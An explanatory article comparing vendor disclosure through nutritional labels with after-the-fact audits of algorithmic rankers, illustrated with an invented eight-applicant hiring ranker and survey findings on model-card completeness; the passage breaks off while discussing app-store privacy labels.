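# Algorithmic decision systems: disclosure in advance versus verification afterwards

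## The two approaches and the dispute between them

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes a decision about people or things, or produces a score or ranking that somebody uses to make one. Such systems approve loans, select tax returns for audit and rank job applicants for recruiters. New York City's law on automated decision systems likewise covers programs that "make or assist in making decisions", as Stoyanovich and Howe note in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models* (2018).

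People can find out in two ways whether an algorithmic decision system deserves their trust. The company or agency behind it can publish a standard set of facts about it, or others can check its properties later by testing it, working out its hidden rule, or asking for a mathematical proof. In 2016 and 2018 Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist then at Drexel University, and several co-authors argued that later checks put the work on the wrong people, and that the system's maker should instead publish something like the nutrition panel on a packet of food. They were answering scholars who preferred checks, and the disagreement continues.

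### Rankers and the parties around them

Much of the dispute concerns rankers, which are decision systems that put a set of items in order. *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (Stoyanovich and Goodman, 2016) describes the simplest kind, the score-based ranker, which applies a formula to each item separately and then sorts the items by score. The formula is often a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. Other rankers, commonly including those in search engines and recommender systems, learn their formula from data.

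SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960, was an early ranking system that caused a scandal. It came to list many airlines' flights, and travel agents across the United States booked through it. According to Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), American's staff noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and the staff picked sorting criteria that favored American's own flights. The airline's president openly told Congress that this was the point of building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, required owners of such systems to disclose the current sorting criteria and their weights to anyone who asked.

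The SABRE affair involved three of the four parties in the later disputes. American Airlines was the vendor, the company or agency that builds or operates the system and could disclose how it works. The travel agents were the users, the people who rely on the system's output. The Board was the regulator, a public body with the power to order disclosure or inspection. The fourth party is the decision subject, a person whom a system scores, ranks or selects. SABRE had no decision subject because it ranked flights.

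These parties want to know different things. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, worked with an external auditor to assess a recruitment tool that a municipality was about to adopt. They describe a candidate who asks why they were rejected, a recruiter who asks how the scores were produced, and an auditor who asks whether all candidates are treated equally. They argue that transparency is therefore a relation between a system and somebody's questions, so the same system can be transparent to the auditor and opaque to the candidate. The European Union's AI Act also assigns different duties to the "provider", who develops or sells the system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. In hiring, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the employer, but an employer that builds its own tool is both.

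### A hiring ranker small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a vendor sells employers a ranker for job applications. For each applicant the software has three numbers between 0 and 1: the result of a written test, a measure of relevant experience, and a mark from a short screening interview. It combines them by the formula

score = 0.5 × test + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × interview

and the four applicants with the highest scores get a full interview with the employer. Eight people apply. Four belong to group X and four to group Y, which could stand for men and women or for any other two groups between which the law forbids discrimination. Group membership does not enter the formula. Vendor, applicants and numbers are all invented.

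| Applicant | Test | Experience | Interview | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .82 | .95 | .70 | X | .835 |
| B | .80 | .90 | .75 | X | .820 |
| C | .84 | .70 | .80 | Y | .790 |
| D | .81 | .75 | .60 | X | .750 |
| E | .83 | .50 | .85 | Y | .735 |
| F | .80 | .55 | .65 | X | .695 |
| G | .84 | .30 | .90 | Y | .690 |
| H | .82 | .20 | .70 | Y | .610 |

A's score, for instance, is 0.41 for the test plus 0.285 for experience plus 0.14 for the screening interview. A, B, C and D go through, three of them from group X and one from group Y.

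Real hiring rankers are more complicated than the invented one. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide a current ranker into five stages. Software first extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions (parsing), then encodes it as vectors, or long lists of numbers. It scores each applicant by how closely their vector matches the job's, or has a large language model recommend a score directly. The highest-scoring applicants form a shortlist, and human recruiters make the final decision. The invented ranker starts at the scoring stage and treats its three inputs as given, so it leaves out any errors introduced by parsing.

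The toy ranker also has a rule that fits on one line, which a language model does not have. A vendor who builds on another company's model may be unable to get the facts that a regulator wants. Punzi and colleagues examine this case and expect gaps in the information that reaches the vendor, then the employer, and finally the applicant. The toy is about as favourable to disclosure as a ranker can be, so any difficulty that appears in it is unlikely to go away in a larger system.

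### Disclosure and retrospective verification

In disclosure, the vendor publishes standard information about the system without waiting for a request. The SABRE rule fell slightly short of this because someone had to ask for the information. Stoyanovich and her co-authors propose presenting the information as a nutritional label, a short, standardized summary of a ranking, model or dataset. A label for the hiring ranker might give the three weights, the attributes that actually separate the top four from the rest, and the shares of X and Y among those invited.

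Retrospective verification means checking, once a system exists or has made decisions, whether it has a particular property. The dispute turns on three methods:

- An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour, from outside or with inside access; an auditor might send in pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.
- Reverse engineering infers a hidden rule from inputs and outputs, as when somebody who has seen the marks and scores of a few applicants solves for the weights.
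- A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement about secret data is true, for example that one and the same formula scored all eight applicants, and reveals nothing else about the data.

Outsiders can carry out many audits, and most reverse engineering, even if the vendor objects. A zero-knowledge proof needs the vendor's cooperation, because only someone who holds the secret data can produce a proof about it.

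### What "interpretability" means in this dispute

Even for a ranker this small, publishing the formula would not show applicants which factor most affects the ranking. An applicant who reads it will conclude that the test matters most, since it carries half the weight. But the eight test results range only from .80 to .84, so the test can put one of these applicants ahead of another by at most 0.02. Experience ranges from .20 to .95, and at a weight of 0.3 it produces gaps of up to 0.225. An employer who sorted the eight by experience alone would invite the same four people.

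Stoyanovich and Goodman used a ranking of 51 computer science departments to show the limits of disclosing a scoring rule. In their hypothetical formula, students' average entrance exam scores count for half the weight and department size for only a fifth. Size would still decide which departments ranked highest, because exam scores were almost the same everywhere and size varied a great deal. They call disclosure of the rule alone "syntactic transparency", and they argue that it does not give people enough understanding even when the input data are also public. They ask for interpretability, which means that people should be able to understand the outcomes produced by the rule and the data together. *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models*, a later paper by Stoyanovich and Howe, extends the definition so that people should be able to understand, trust and if necessary contest both the process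 and its results.

The argument over disclosure is about outcomes, but researchers who study neural networks use "interpretability" for something else. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. The branch they survey, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. A system can be interpretable in one sense and not the other. The hiring ranker is only a line of arithmetic, with no hidden mechanism, yet it is uninterpretable in Stoyanovich and Goodman's sense to anyone who has not seen how the applicants' marks are spread. Conversely, a recruiter could learn from a good label that a neural network's shortlists consist almost entirely of people with long experience, and could act on that without knowing anything about the network's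 neurons.

### The claim of 2016 and 2018

By the mid-2010s, a number of scholars had come to doubt that transparency could make algorithms accountable. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) gave several reasons in *Accountable Algorithms*, a short conference essay. Some systems have to stay partly secret, because people would game them or because the data are private. Experts often cannot predict from a program's code what it will do. And publishing a program does not prove that the vendor ran it, or ran it only once. The organiser of a lottery could rerun fair code until the person they want wins. The essay called instead for evidence, above all of procedural regularity, which means that all decisions came from one rule, fixed in advance and applied consistently. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in a law review article of the same title, concluded that disclosing source code is often neither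 necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Others reached similar conclusions in different ways. Sandvig and colleagues had already proposed auditing internet platforms the way economists audit landlords and employers for discrimination. In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) argued that the public could not keep online platforms' copyright enforcement software in check by passively reading what companies disclose, and should probe it with experiments.

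Stoyanovich and Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, replied in August 2016 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had just amplified calls for algorithmic transparency. Recent scholarship, they wrote, had "devalued transparency in favor of verification". They accepted zero-knowledge proofs, audits and reverse engineering as valid, but did not want to give up on disclosure. In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) presented Ranking Facts, a web tool that generates such labels, and stated the contrast in the form still used. Most research, they wrote, had aimed to help an analyst "retroactively verify particular properties rather than proactively exposing a standard suite of information".

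One of the three arguments for the vendor's side of that contrast concerns effort. Both texts say that later checks place a significant burden on users, and the 2016 post adds that the inquiry may be expensive and come to nothing. An applicant whom the hiring ranker placed fifth would have to find other applicants, collect their marks and do the algebra, and might learn only that the vendor had applied its formula correctly.

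Stoyanovich and Goodman also objected that "Proofs are useful only when you know what you are looking for". A recruiter could obtain a flawless proof that one formula scored all eight applicants and still not know that experience decides the outcome, because the recruiter had not thought to ask. Similarly, they warned that people who reverse engineer a system may end up confirming a suspicion if they choose test cases to fit it. This argument is explicit only in 2016, and the 2018 paper only hints at it with the word "particular". A check covers the property that somebody thought to check, whereas a standard label would show the same list of facts to everyone, including those who suspect nothing.

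The last part of the argument is that the vendor can better explain the result because it produced it. Stoyanovich and Goodman call the vendor the "least cost avoider", a term from the economics of law for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Both texts rely on a comparison with food. Yang and colleagues point out that without labels, shoppers would have to set up a chemistry lab to learn what they were eating.

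The claim became slightly stronger between the two versions. The 2016 version put the burden "more squarely" on the vendor, who might reveal only part of how the algorithm works. The 2018 version put it on the vendor instead of the users. Both versions are vague about who does the checking. Yang and colleagues mention an analyst who verifies properties and, two sentences later, a burden on users, but an analyst at a university or a regulator is seldom the recruiter who reads the shortlist. Neither version addresses how much of the burden falls on users when someone else checks for them.

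The two sides agreed more about the problem than the word "versus" suggests. Sandvig and colleagues also thought that nobody could interpret a complex algorithm just by reading it, and that discrimination might come from the combination of an algorithm and its data. This is very nearly Stoyanovich and Goodman's objection to syntactic transparency. Kroll and colleagues also wanted some work done in advance. Under their scheme, the vendor has to design the system for accountability from the start and fix its rule before knowing whom the rule will affect, so that the system can be checked later. Perel and Elkin-Koren even call their tinkering "proactive", the word that Yang and colleagues reserve for disclosure. The two sides disagreed mainly over who should have to act first, the vendor or the people who have doubts about the system.

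Recent writing is still divided in this way. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) calls for stronger auditing powers, mandatory reporting and rights of challenge, and warns against treating public disclosure of a system's operating criteria as a substitute for oversight. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the food comparison, arguing that nutrition labels are a poor model because they are weakly enforced. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that a person who is told "your risk score was 0.73" has an explanation but no means of verifying the score or showing that it is wrong. Stewart therefore proposes a right to resubmit one's case with altered inputs and see whether the decision changes. Stoyanovich and Goodman saw testing as a burden on individuals, whereas Stewart sees it as something they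 lack and ought to have. The two proposals overlap in one respect, however, since the 2016 post also suggested that vendors offer a widget in which the people ranked could change their inputs and see the result.

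## What a label for a ranking says and how it is computed

### Why the formula is not enough

Stoyanovich and Goodman identified four sources of opacity, or reasons why someone who knows a ranker's formula may still not understand its ranking. Their table of computer science departments came from CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their average number of publications across research areas. The site publishes both its method and its data, so any remaining opacity is not due to secrecy.

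A score is absolute, but a rank depends on how everyone else scored. The University of Illinois's score of 10.5 means little without knowing that Carnegie Mellon, at the top of the table, scored 18.3 and the departments at the bottom scored 1.4. In the invented hiring ranker, D's score of .750 was enough for fourth place and a full interview. If a ninth applicant had scored .760, D would have missed the full interview with the same marks and under the same formula.

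An attribute's weight also differs from its impact, as with the hiring test whose results were tightly bunched. Correlation between attributes can widen the difference. In Stoyanovich and Goodman's hypothetical formula for ranking departments, size affects the score more than its weight alone would imply, partly because large departments also publish more, which also raises their score.

A ranking may be unstable because some items are tied or nearly tied. Carnegie Mellon leads MIT by 3.3 points, whereas Illinois, in fifth place, leads the University of Washington by only 0.2. Neighbouring scores between ranks 16 and 48 differ by at most 0.3. A reader who sees only the ranks cannot tell a wide gap from a near tie. In the hiring ranker, D leads E by 0.015, and E would have ranked above D if an interviewer had given E .93 instead of .85.

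Finally, the method may be unstable, meaning that a small change in the weights reorders the items. Suppose the vendor of the hiring ranker moves 0.05 of weight from experience to the screening interview, so that the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. D's score falls to 0.7425 and E's rises to 0.7525. The top four are now A, B, C and E, two from each group, instead of three from X and one from Y. The choice of weight for experience therefore affects who gets an interview, though it would be hard to argue that 0.3 is right and 0.25 is wrong.

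### Recipe and ingredients

Ranking Facts, the label generator that Yang and colleagues built, takes as input a complete table of items and their attributes. The person making the label chooses and weights the numerical attributes used for ranking, and names at least one sensitive attribute, such as gender. The tool then produces a page of panels, each with a summary and a detailed view.

The Recipe panel provides syntactic transparency by listing the attributes in the formula with their weights. The Ingredients panel is meant to correct the impression this gives by listing the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not the formula uses them. One way to find these attributes is to fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the attributes and list those with the largest fitted weights. Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman (2016) did this for the CSRankings scores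 in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, a set of conference slides, using attributes such as exam scores, admission rates and numbers of faculty. The number of faculty received a fitted weight of 1.02, and the next attribute received 0.05. They concluded that the site ranks largely by department size, although size is not in its formula.

The detailed views add the minimum, median and maximum of each attribute, both among the top ten and among all items. In the mock label on the 2016 slides, the median department in the top ten has 55 faculty, compared with 32 overall, while the median exam score is 796 in the top ten and 790 overall. An attribute whose values look the same in the top ten as overall cannot be what puts a department there. When Yang and colleagues ran their tool on the departments, exam scores appeared in the Recipe but not in the Ingredients.

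The two panels for the hiring ranker would look roughly like this. The last column is a rank correlation. It is 1 if sorting by the attribute gives the same order as sorting by score, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Attribute | Weight | Median, top four | Median, all eight | Largest gap in score | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.5 | .815 | .820 | .020 | −.18 |
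| Experience | 0.3 | .825 | .625 | .225 | .95 |
| Interview | 0.2 | .725 | .725 | .060 | −.11 |

The successful applicants differed from the rest in experience, but they did no better on the test or the screening interview than the applicants as a whole. The small negative correlations are meaningless with only eight applicants.

However, an attribute may top the list only because it is associated with another attribute that actually affects rank. A department that took the CSRankings result as advice would hire more staff, but its rank would rise only if they published. Stoyanovich and Goodman also warn that such correlations often hold in one part of a ranking but not in another, which a single list for the whole ranking cannot show.

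### Stability

The label that Stoyanovich and Goodman sketched in 2016 covered close scores but left out sensitivity to weights, because how to measure and present it was still an open technical problem. The detailed view of the Stability panel in Ranking Facts also uses the scores. It plots them in order of rank and fits one straight line to the top ten and another to the whole list. If a line is flat, neighbouring items have nearly equal scores, so a small change could swap them. In their example, Yang and colleagues call the ranking unstable if the slope is 0.25 or lower.

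The line fitted to the hiring ranker's scores falls by 0.030 per place, far short of the 0.25 threshold, so the ranking counts as unstable. If the vendor reported the same scores out of 100, the slope would be 3.0 and the ranking would count as stable. Eight scores between 0 and 1 could never reach the threshold, since the steepest possible slope is 0.19. Yang and colleagues do not say how to scale the axes. Stretching both to run from 0 to 1 gives a slope of 0.94, which is stable again. The threshold therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the units. Even then, an average slope hides the gap that matters most to the applicants, between fourth and fifth place.

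Many combinations of weights can produce the same ranking. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) defines a ranking's stability as the share of all possible combinations that produce exactly that ranking. If the share is tiny, a reader may suspect that the vendor picked the weights to get the result. Since some weights would be absurd, the vendor can restrict the calculation to an acceptable region, such as all weights close to its own.

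Asudeh and colleagues tried the measure on two published rankings. CSMetrics ranks computer science institutions by a mixture of measured and predicted citations, and changing the balance between the two can produce 336 different orders of its top 100. The published order covers 0.32% of the possible balances, which is about the average for the 336, and 107 others are more stable. In the most stable order, Cornell replaces the University of Toronto in the top ten. For FIFA's ranking of national football teams, they searched only among weights very close to FIFA's own. The official ranking, which FIFA used to seed the 2018 World Cup, was not among the hundred most stable they found.

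The hiring ranker's stability can be computed by hand if the test keeps its weight of 0.5 and the other 0.5 is divided between experience and interview. The published order of all eight applicants holds whenever experience has a weight between 0.29 and 0.46, which is 34% of the possible divisions, and no other order covers as much. The same four people go through whenever experience has more than 0.27, or 46% of the divisions. The ranking is therefore fairly stable by Asudeh and colleagues' definition, but the vendor's actual weight for experience, 0.30, is only 0.01 from the point where the order changes and 0.03 from the point where D loses the interview to E. Asudeh and colleagues stress that stability is a property of a ranking and not of a set of weights, so a reader can't tell from a high figure whether the vendor's own weights are in the middle of the stable region or on its edge.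 They left mapping those edges to future work.

Almost any change of weights will swap some pair far down a long list, so *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) gives partial credit to rankings that are similar to the published one. The user chooses a measure of distance between rankings, each alternative ranking gets a credit of e^(−distance), and the stability is the average credit over all acceptable weights. In one of the paper's tests, with 500 universities and small changes to equal weights, only 7.05% of the changes kept exactly the same top 100, but on average more than 98 of the original 100 stayed in. In another, with 30 universities, only ten of two million random weightings reproduced the full order, but 98% of the two million kept at least four of the top five.

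The measured stability of a ranking depends a good deal on the choice of distance. Suppose the vendor of the hiring ranker regards any experience weight from 0.25 to 0.35 as equally acceptable, with the interview's weight changing to compensate. The exact order then stays the same in 60% of cases and the shortlist in 80%, and on average 95% of the original four applicants stay on the shortlist. A recruiter might reasonably quote the last figure, since the shortlist never changes by more than one person. The 80% figure is more relevant to applicant D, who could be that person. Chen and Jagadish leave the choice of distance to the user and caution that a stable ranking need not be the most appropriate one.

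A vendor can use the same mathematics before publishing anything. MithraRanking, a system by Guan, Asudeh and their colleagues, helps a ranking's designer find weights within an acceptable range that make the result more stable or fairer. It would presumably work just as well for finding weights that make the label look better.

### Fairness and diversity

The Fairness panel reports whether a ranking passes three statistical tests for a protected group. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, also called FA\*IR, along with an algorithm that reorders rankings until they pass. The test compares the actual ranking with a hypothetical one in which a biased coin flip determines, at each place, whether the next person comes from the protected group. The probability that the flip selects the protected group is p, the minimum share that the group ought to have.

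For every k, the test counts the protected candidates among the top k. If there are x of them, it calculates the probability that k tosses would produce x or fewer, which is given by the binomial distribution:

F(x; k, p) = sum over j from 0 to x of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. If the probability is at or below a chosen significance level for any k, the ranking fails. With p = 0.5 and a level of 0.1, having nobody from the protected group in the top three is acceptable, because three tosses come out that way 12.5% of the time. Nobody in the top four is not, because the probability drops to 6.25%. Working through each k in this way gives a minimum for every length of list, which the hiring ranking meets if Y is the protected group:

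| Top k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum from Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Actual from Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

This test is easy to pass with so few people. Four tosses of a fair coin give one Y or none 31% of the time, so three X and one Y is unremarkable, and only a shortlist with no Y would fail. The impact ratio, which compares the groups' selection rates without accounting for chance, gives a different result for the same top four.

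Checking many values of k gives a fair ranking many chances to fail by bad luck. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each check more lenient. For a top 100 with p = 0.5, the significance level for each check must drop from 0.1 to about 0.02 to keep the overall failure rate for fair rankings at 10%. For some shorter lists, no corrected level gives exactly 10%. The hiring ranking does not need the correction, because a ranking of eight made by fair coin tosses fails at least one check only 9.4% of the time.

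The value of p is harder to settle because it has to come from outside the data. Zehlike and colleagues expect it to come from a law or a voluntary commitment, and mention Spain's rule that women must make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. The hiring ranking would still pass at p = 0.6 but fail at 0.7, which requires one Y in the top two. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes that FA\*IR assumes that differences between the groups' scores result from their different circumstances. Someone who thinks the scores measure merit accurately has no reason to accept FA\*IR's minimums.

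The panel has two other tests. One compares the protected group's share of the top k with its share of everybody, here 25% against 50%. The other measures how often a member of the protected group ranks above somebody outside it, which happens in 3 of the 16 possible pairs in the hiring ranking. If the eight names were shuffled at random, a result at least as bad for Y would come up 7 times in 70, exactly at the 0.1 threshold. Yang and colleagues were still developing their pairwise measure in 2018, so their version may give a different figure. Even so, a ranking can pass one test comfortably and be borderline on another, which a single "fair" or "unfair" label would conceal.

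All three tests in the 2018 tool work only with two groups. Yang and colleagues had to divide the departments into large and small to test for fairness by size, and they could not yet test an attribute with many categories, such as ethnicity. The Diversity panel can handle any number of categories. It draws two pie charts for each chosen attribute, one for the top ten and one for the whole list. For the departments, the charts show that no small department made the top ten. For the hiring ranker, the chart for the top of the list would show three X and one Y, and the chart for the whole list would show four of each. The panel gives no verdict, so it needs no p or significance level, and a recruiter can read it without knowing statistics.

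### Explaining one applicant's place

All these panels describe the ranking as a whole. They do not tell E why D got the last interview. Researchers have since turned to explanations of single places, mostly with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the attributes, and the result might be a score, a rank or a place on the shortlist. The Shapley value of attribute i is

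φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of attributes and S runs through every set of attributes that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the result when the attributes in S have the applicant's own values and the rest have values taken from somebody else. In words, one swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the result changes on average when attribute i's turn comes.

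SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, explains scores. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), including Stoyanovich, argue that scores are the wrong thing to explain in a ranking, because an item's score can change without changing the ranking. Their software computes Shapley values for an item's score, its rank, its presence in the top k, and its order relative to another particular item.

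D and E show the difference when we start with E's marks and replace them with D's. If the result is the score, each mark contributes its weight times the difference between D's mark and E's. D gains .075 from experience and loses .050 on the interview and .010 on the test, so D finishes .015 ahead. If the result is instead a place on the shortlist, every mixture of the two sets of marks that includes D's experience makes the top four, and no mixture without it does (E's marks unchanged would only tie with E, which counts as missing out). Experience therefore gets a Shapley value of 1, and the test and the interview get 0.

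The explanation shows well why D is ahead, but it is a poor guide to how E could catch up. With a test result of .87 instead of .83, E would have scored .755 and overtaken D, even though the explanation assigns the test no contribution. How much another point on the test would raise E's score depends on the test's weight, which is in the Recipe. Pliatsika and colleagues offer their explanations partly to help people improve their position, and for that purpose the formula and the score at the cutoff may be more useful to an applicant.

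A case study of a newer CSRankings table with 189 departments shows how much an explanation can depend on whether it covers a department's rank or its score. Texas A&M ranks 34th. Measured from the middle of the table, at 94.5, computer systems moves the department up 20.8 places, artificial intelligence 19.5, interdisciplinary research 18.7 and theory 2.0. When its score is explained instead, interdisciplinary research comes first, systems drops to third, and theory counts against the department. The researchers also tested explanations on 13 people from their own university. Those who saw explanations of ranks answered 73% of the questions correctly, against 67% for those who saw explanations of scores. With only six or seven people in each group, nearly all of them academics, this difference is weak evidence.

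*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) treats each weight as a player in a game, replaces the weights with random alternatives and measures the effect on the whole order, the top k or one item. A vendor could use this method to report how much the ranking depends on having chosen a weight of 0.3 for experience, which neither the Recipe nor the Ingredients can show. Some of these values are intractable to compute exactly when there are many attributes. Exact calculation is feasible for a ranker with a small, fixed number of attributes, and random sampling gives good approximations in every case the paper studies.

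### What changes when the ranker is learned

A ranker that has learned its formula from data may have no Recipe that a person could read and no small set of weights to vary as Asudeh and colleagues do. Most of the other panels can still be computed. Fairness and Diversity need only the finished order and each person's group, and the slope test needs only the scores. The Ingredients can come from a simple model fitted to the output, as in the slides of Stoyanovich and colleagues, who assumed that nobody could run the ranker on new data.

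Shapley methods add the most here. They don't need access to a model's inner workings, as long as someone can change its inputs and see the outputs. Pliatsika and colleagues trained two rankers on a dataset of applicants to a moving company, which recorded each applicant's sex, race, and ability to lift weights. One ranker made almost no use of sex, but race moved applicants up by around 400 places out of 2,000 through much of the list. The other relied heavily on both sex and race, and in some parts of the ranking lifting ability hardly mattered. Retraining the rankers on data adjusted for fairness helped near the top but left much of the bias in place further down. A list of who ranked where could have shown that one group did worse, but not which attribute each ranker was using.

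*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) applies the same idea to search engines and computes how much each feature contributes to the order of a whole list of documents. This suits a search page, but Pliatsika and colleagues object that it does not carry over to hiring or lending, where each person needs their own explanation.

Computing an exact explanation of one person's rank took more than half an hour for a model with ten attributes and about 3,500 people, and each further attribute doubles the work. Sampling cut the time to under ten seconds, and the contributions still added up almost exactly to the person's actual rank. ShaRP assumes that the data come as a table with a modest number of named columns. A language model that reads a whole CV has no such columns, so somebody would first have to decide what counts as an attribute.

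### What makes a label good

Stoyanovich and Howe proposed seven properties that distinguish a nutritional label from more general forms of metadata, or data about data. Four of them concern human readers:

- Comprehensible: the label is short, simple and clear, and does not recount every processing step.
- Consultative: the reader can act on it, as when a university invests in research to improve its rank.
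- Comparable: labels for similar products allow a comparison, which implies a common standard.
- Concrete: it goes beyond general statements about where the data came from, so that somebody can decide whether to use them.

The other three are there because software also consumes datasets and models, often in long chains:

- Computable: a machine can read the label and, for instance, warn of a likely misuse.
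- Composable: when somebody merges two datasets, their labels can be merged too. This can be difficult, because a group may be well represented in each dataset and scarce among the records that they share.
- Concomitant: the label travels with the data, and each processing step updates it.

The label above for the hiring ranker is concrete, and most of it would fit on half a page. Its main weakness is comparability. Somebody had to choose the shortlist length, the protected group, p, the significance level, the slope test's units and the range of acceptable weights, and several of these choices could turn a good result into a bad one. If each vendor makes its own choices, an employer cannot compare two vendors' labels even when every number on both is correct.

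The hiring label also describes only these eight applicants. If the next group's test results ran from .40 to .90, the test could separate applicants' scores by 0.25, more than experience does now, and the Ingredients panel might list it first. Pliatsika and colleagues saw such a shift in real data when they used the same method to rank people by predicted income in two American states. Race was among the most influential attributes in Alaska but had little effect in Texas, where education mattered far more. A vendor can print the weights once, when it sells the software, but the rest of the label must be recomputed for every vacancy from applicants' data, which the employer may hold and the vendor may not.

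## Where disclosure falls short

The label for the invented hiring ranker was easy to make because all the numbers were available and nobody had a reason to hide them. Real vendors have published labels of some kind for years, mostly for datasets, AI models and mobile apps. Researchers have measured how many of these labels are incomplete or wrong, and have run some experiments on their readers.

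### What vendors leave out

Several standard forms of documentation for AI appeared at about the same time as Ranking Facts. Datasheets for datasets are modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. The people who create a dataset write its datasheet, which covers the origin of the data, test results and relevant regulations, as well as more subjective topics such as likely biases and suitable uses. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a label with seven modules, ranging from a plain description of the file to plots of correlations between variables. Only the description is compulsory. Anyone may produce the label, which is mainly for specialists choosing data to train a model. A model card describes how developers trained and tested a model, what the model is for, and what its limitations are.

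None of these documents describes a particular ranking. A model card for the hiring ranker could give the formula and warn that the vendor had tested it only on office jobs, but it could not show that experience decided who got an interview for this vacancy. Model cards are still good evidence of whether vendors fill in a standard form, because so many are collected on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The site encourages developers to attach a card to whatever they upload.

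*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, although those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the 32,111 cards found that nearly three quarters had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

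Only 2% of all the cards covered environmental impact, and in 85% of those a model-building tool wrote that section automatically. Environmental impact and training were the only sections that were becoming more common. Perhaps developers seldom fill in sections that software doesn't fill in for them. If so, a label that software computes from the data, as Ranking Facts does, is more likely to be complete than one that someone has to write.

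Datasets were documented even less often than models. According to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), 40% of the models on the site in July 2022 had a card with anything in it, compared with 28% of the datasets.

A count from 2026 shows little sign of progress. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to convert the documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable inventories. The program found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models, an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%, and the names of datasets for 39.4%. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, though the two are not strictly comparable because the earlier one left out models without cards. Models with a research paper had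 fuller documentation. Among models with both a paper and named datasets, 49% listed limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither.

Placeholder text can hide omissions in a standard form, because a reader is more likely to notice an empty box. Nearly every model in this sample had something in the description box, but only 211 of the 97,940 had more than placeholder text.

Some of these figures are probably too low. The program found no evaluation metrics for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found them in over 90% of 100 cards from the same site. Erfan and colleagues warn that the program's method of extracting text may affect which fields appear. A patient human reader would presumably find more. But Stoyanovich and Howe wanted software to be able to read labels too, and it evidently can't read much of this documentation.

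*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average was 40.7 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and Midjourney and xAI at 14. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They tended to publish evaluations, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. The typical developer on Hugging Face does roughly the reverse, describing the training but leaving out the evaluations. This may be because testing takes work that a hobbyist may never do, while a large company's training data would interest its competitors and the copyright holders who might sue it.

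The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the measurement, since the 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. But some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was one of the highest.

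The earlier rise may be more useful for understanding disclosure. For the 2023 edition, the researchers looked for information that was already public. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Presumably the companies could have published much of it before. Companies are meant to disclose without being asked, but here a request from outsiders who were scoring them made a large difference.

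### What vendors get wrong

A complete label may still be false. App stores have provided the largest trial of labels that vendors fill in themselves. Since December 2020, Apple has asked developers to declare what data their apps collect and why, and Google has done the same since 2022. Both stores show the answers in a short standard format on each app's page, but Apple states that it has not verified them.

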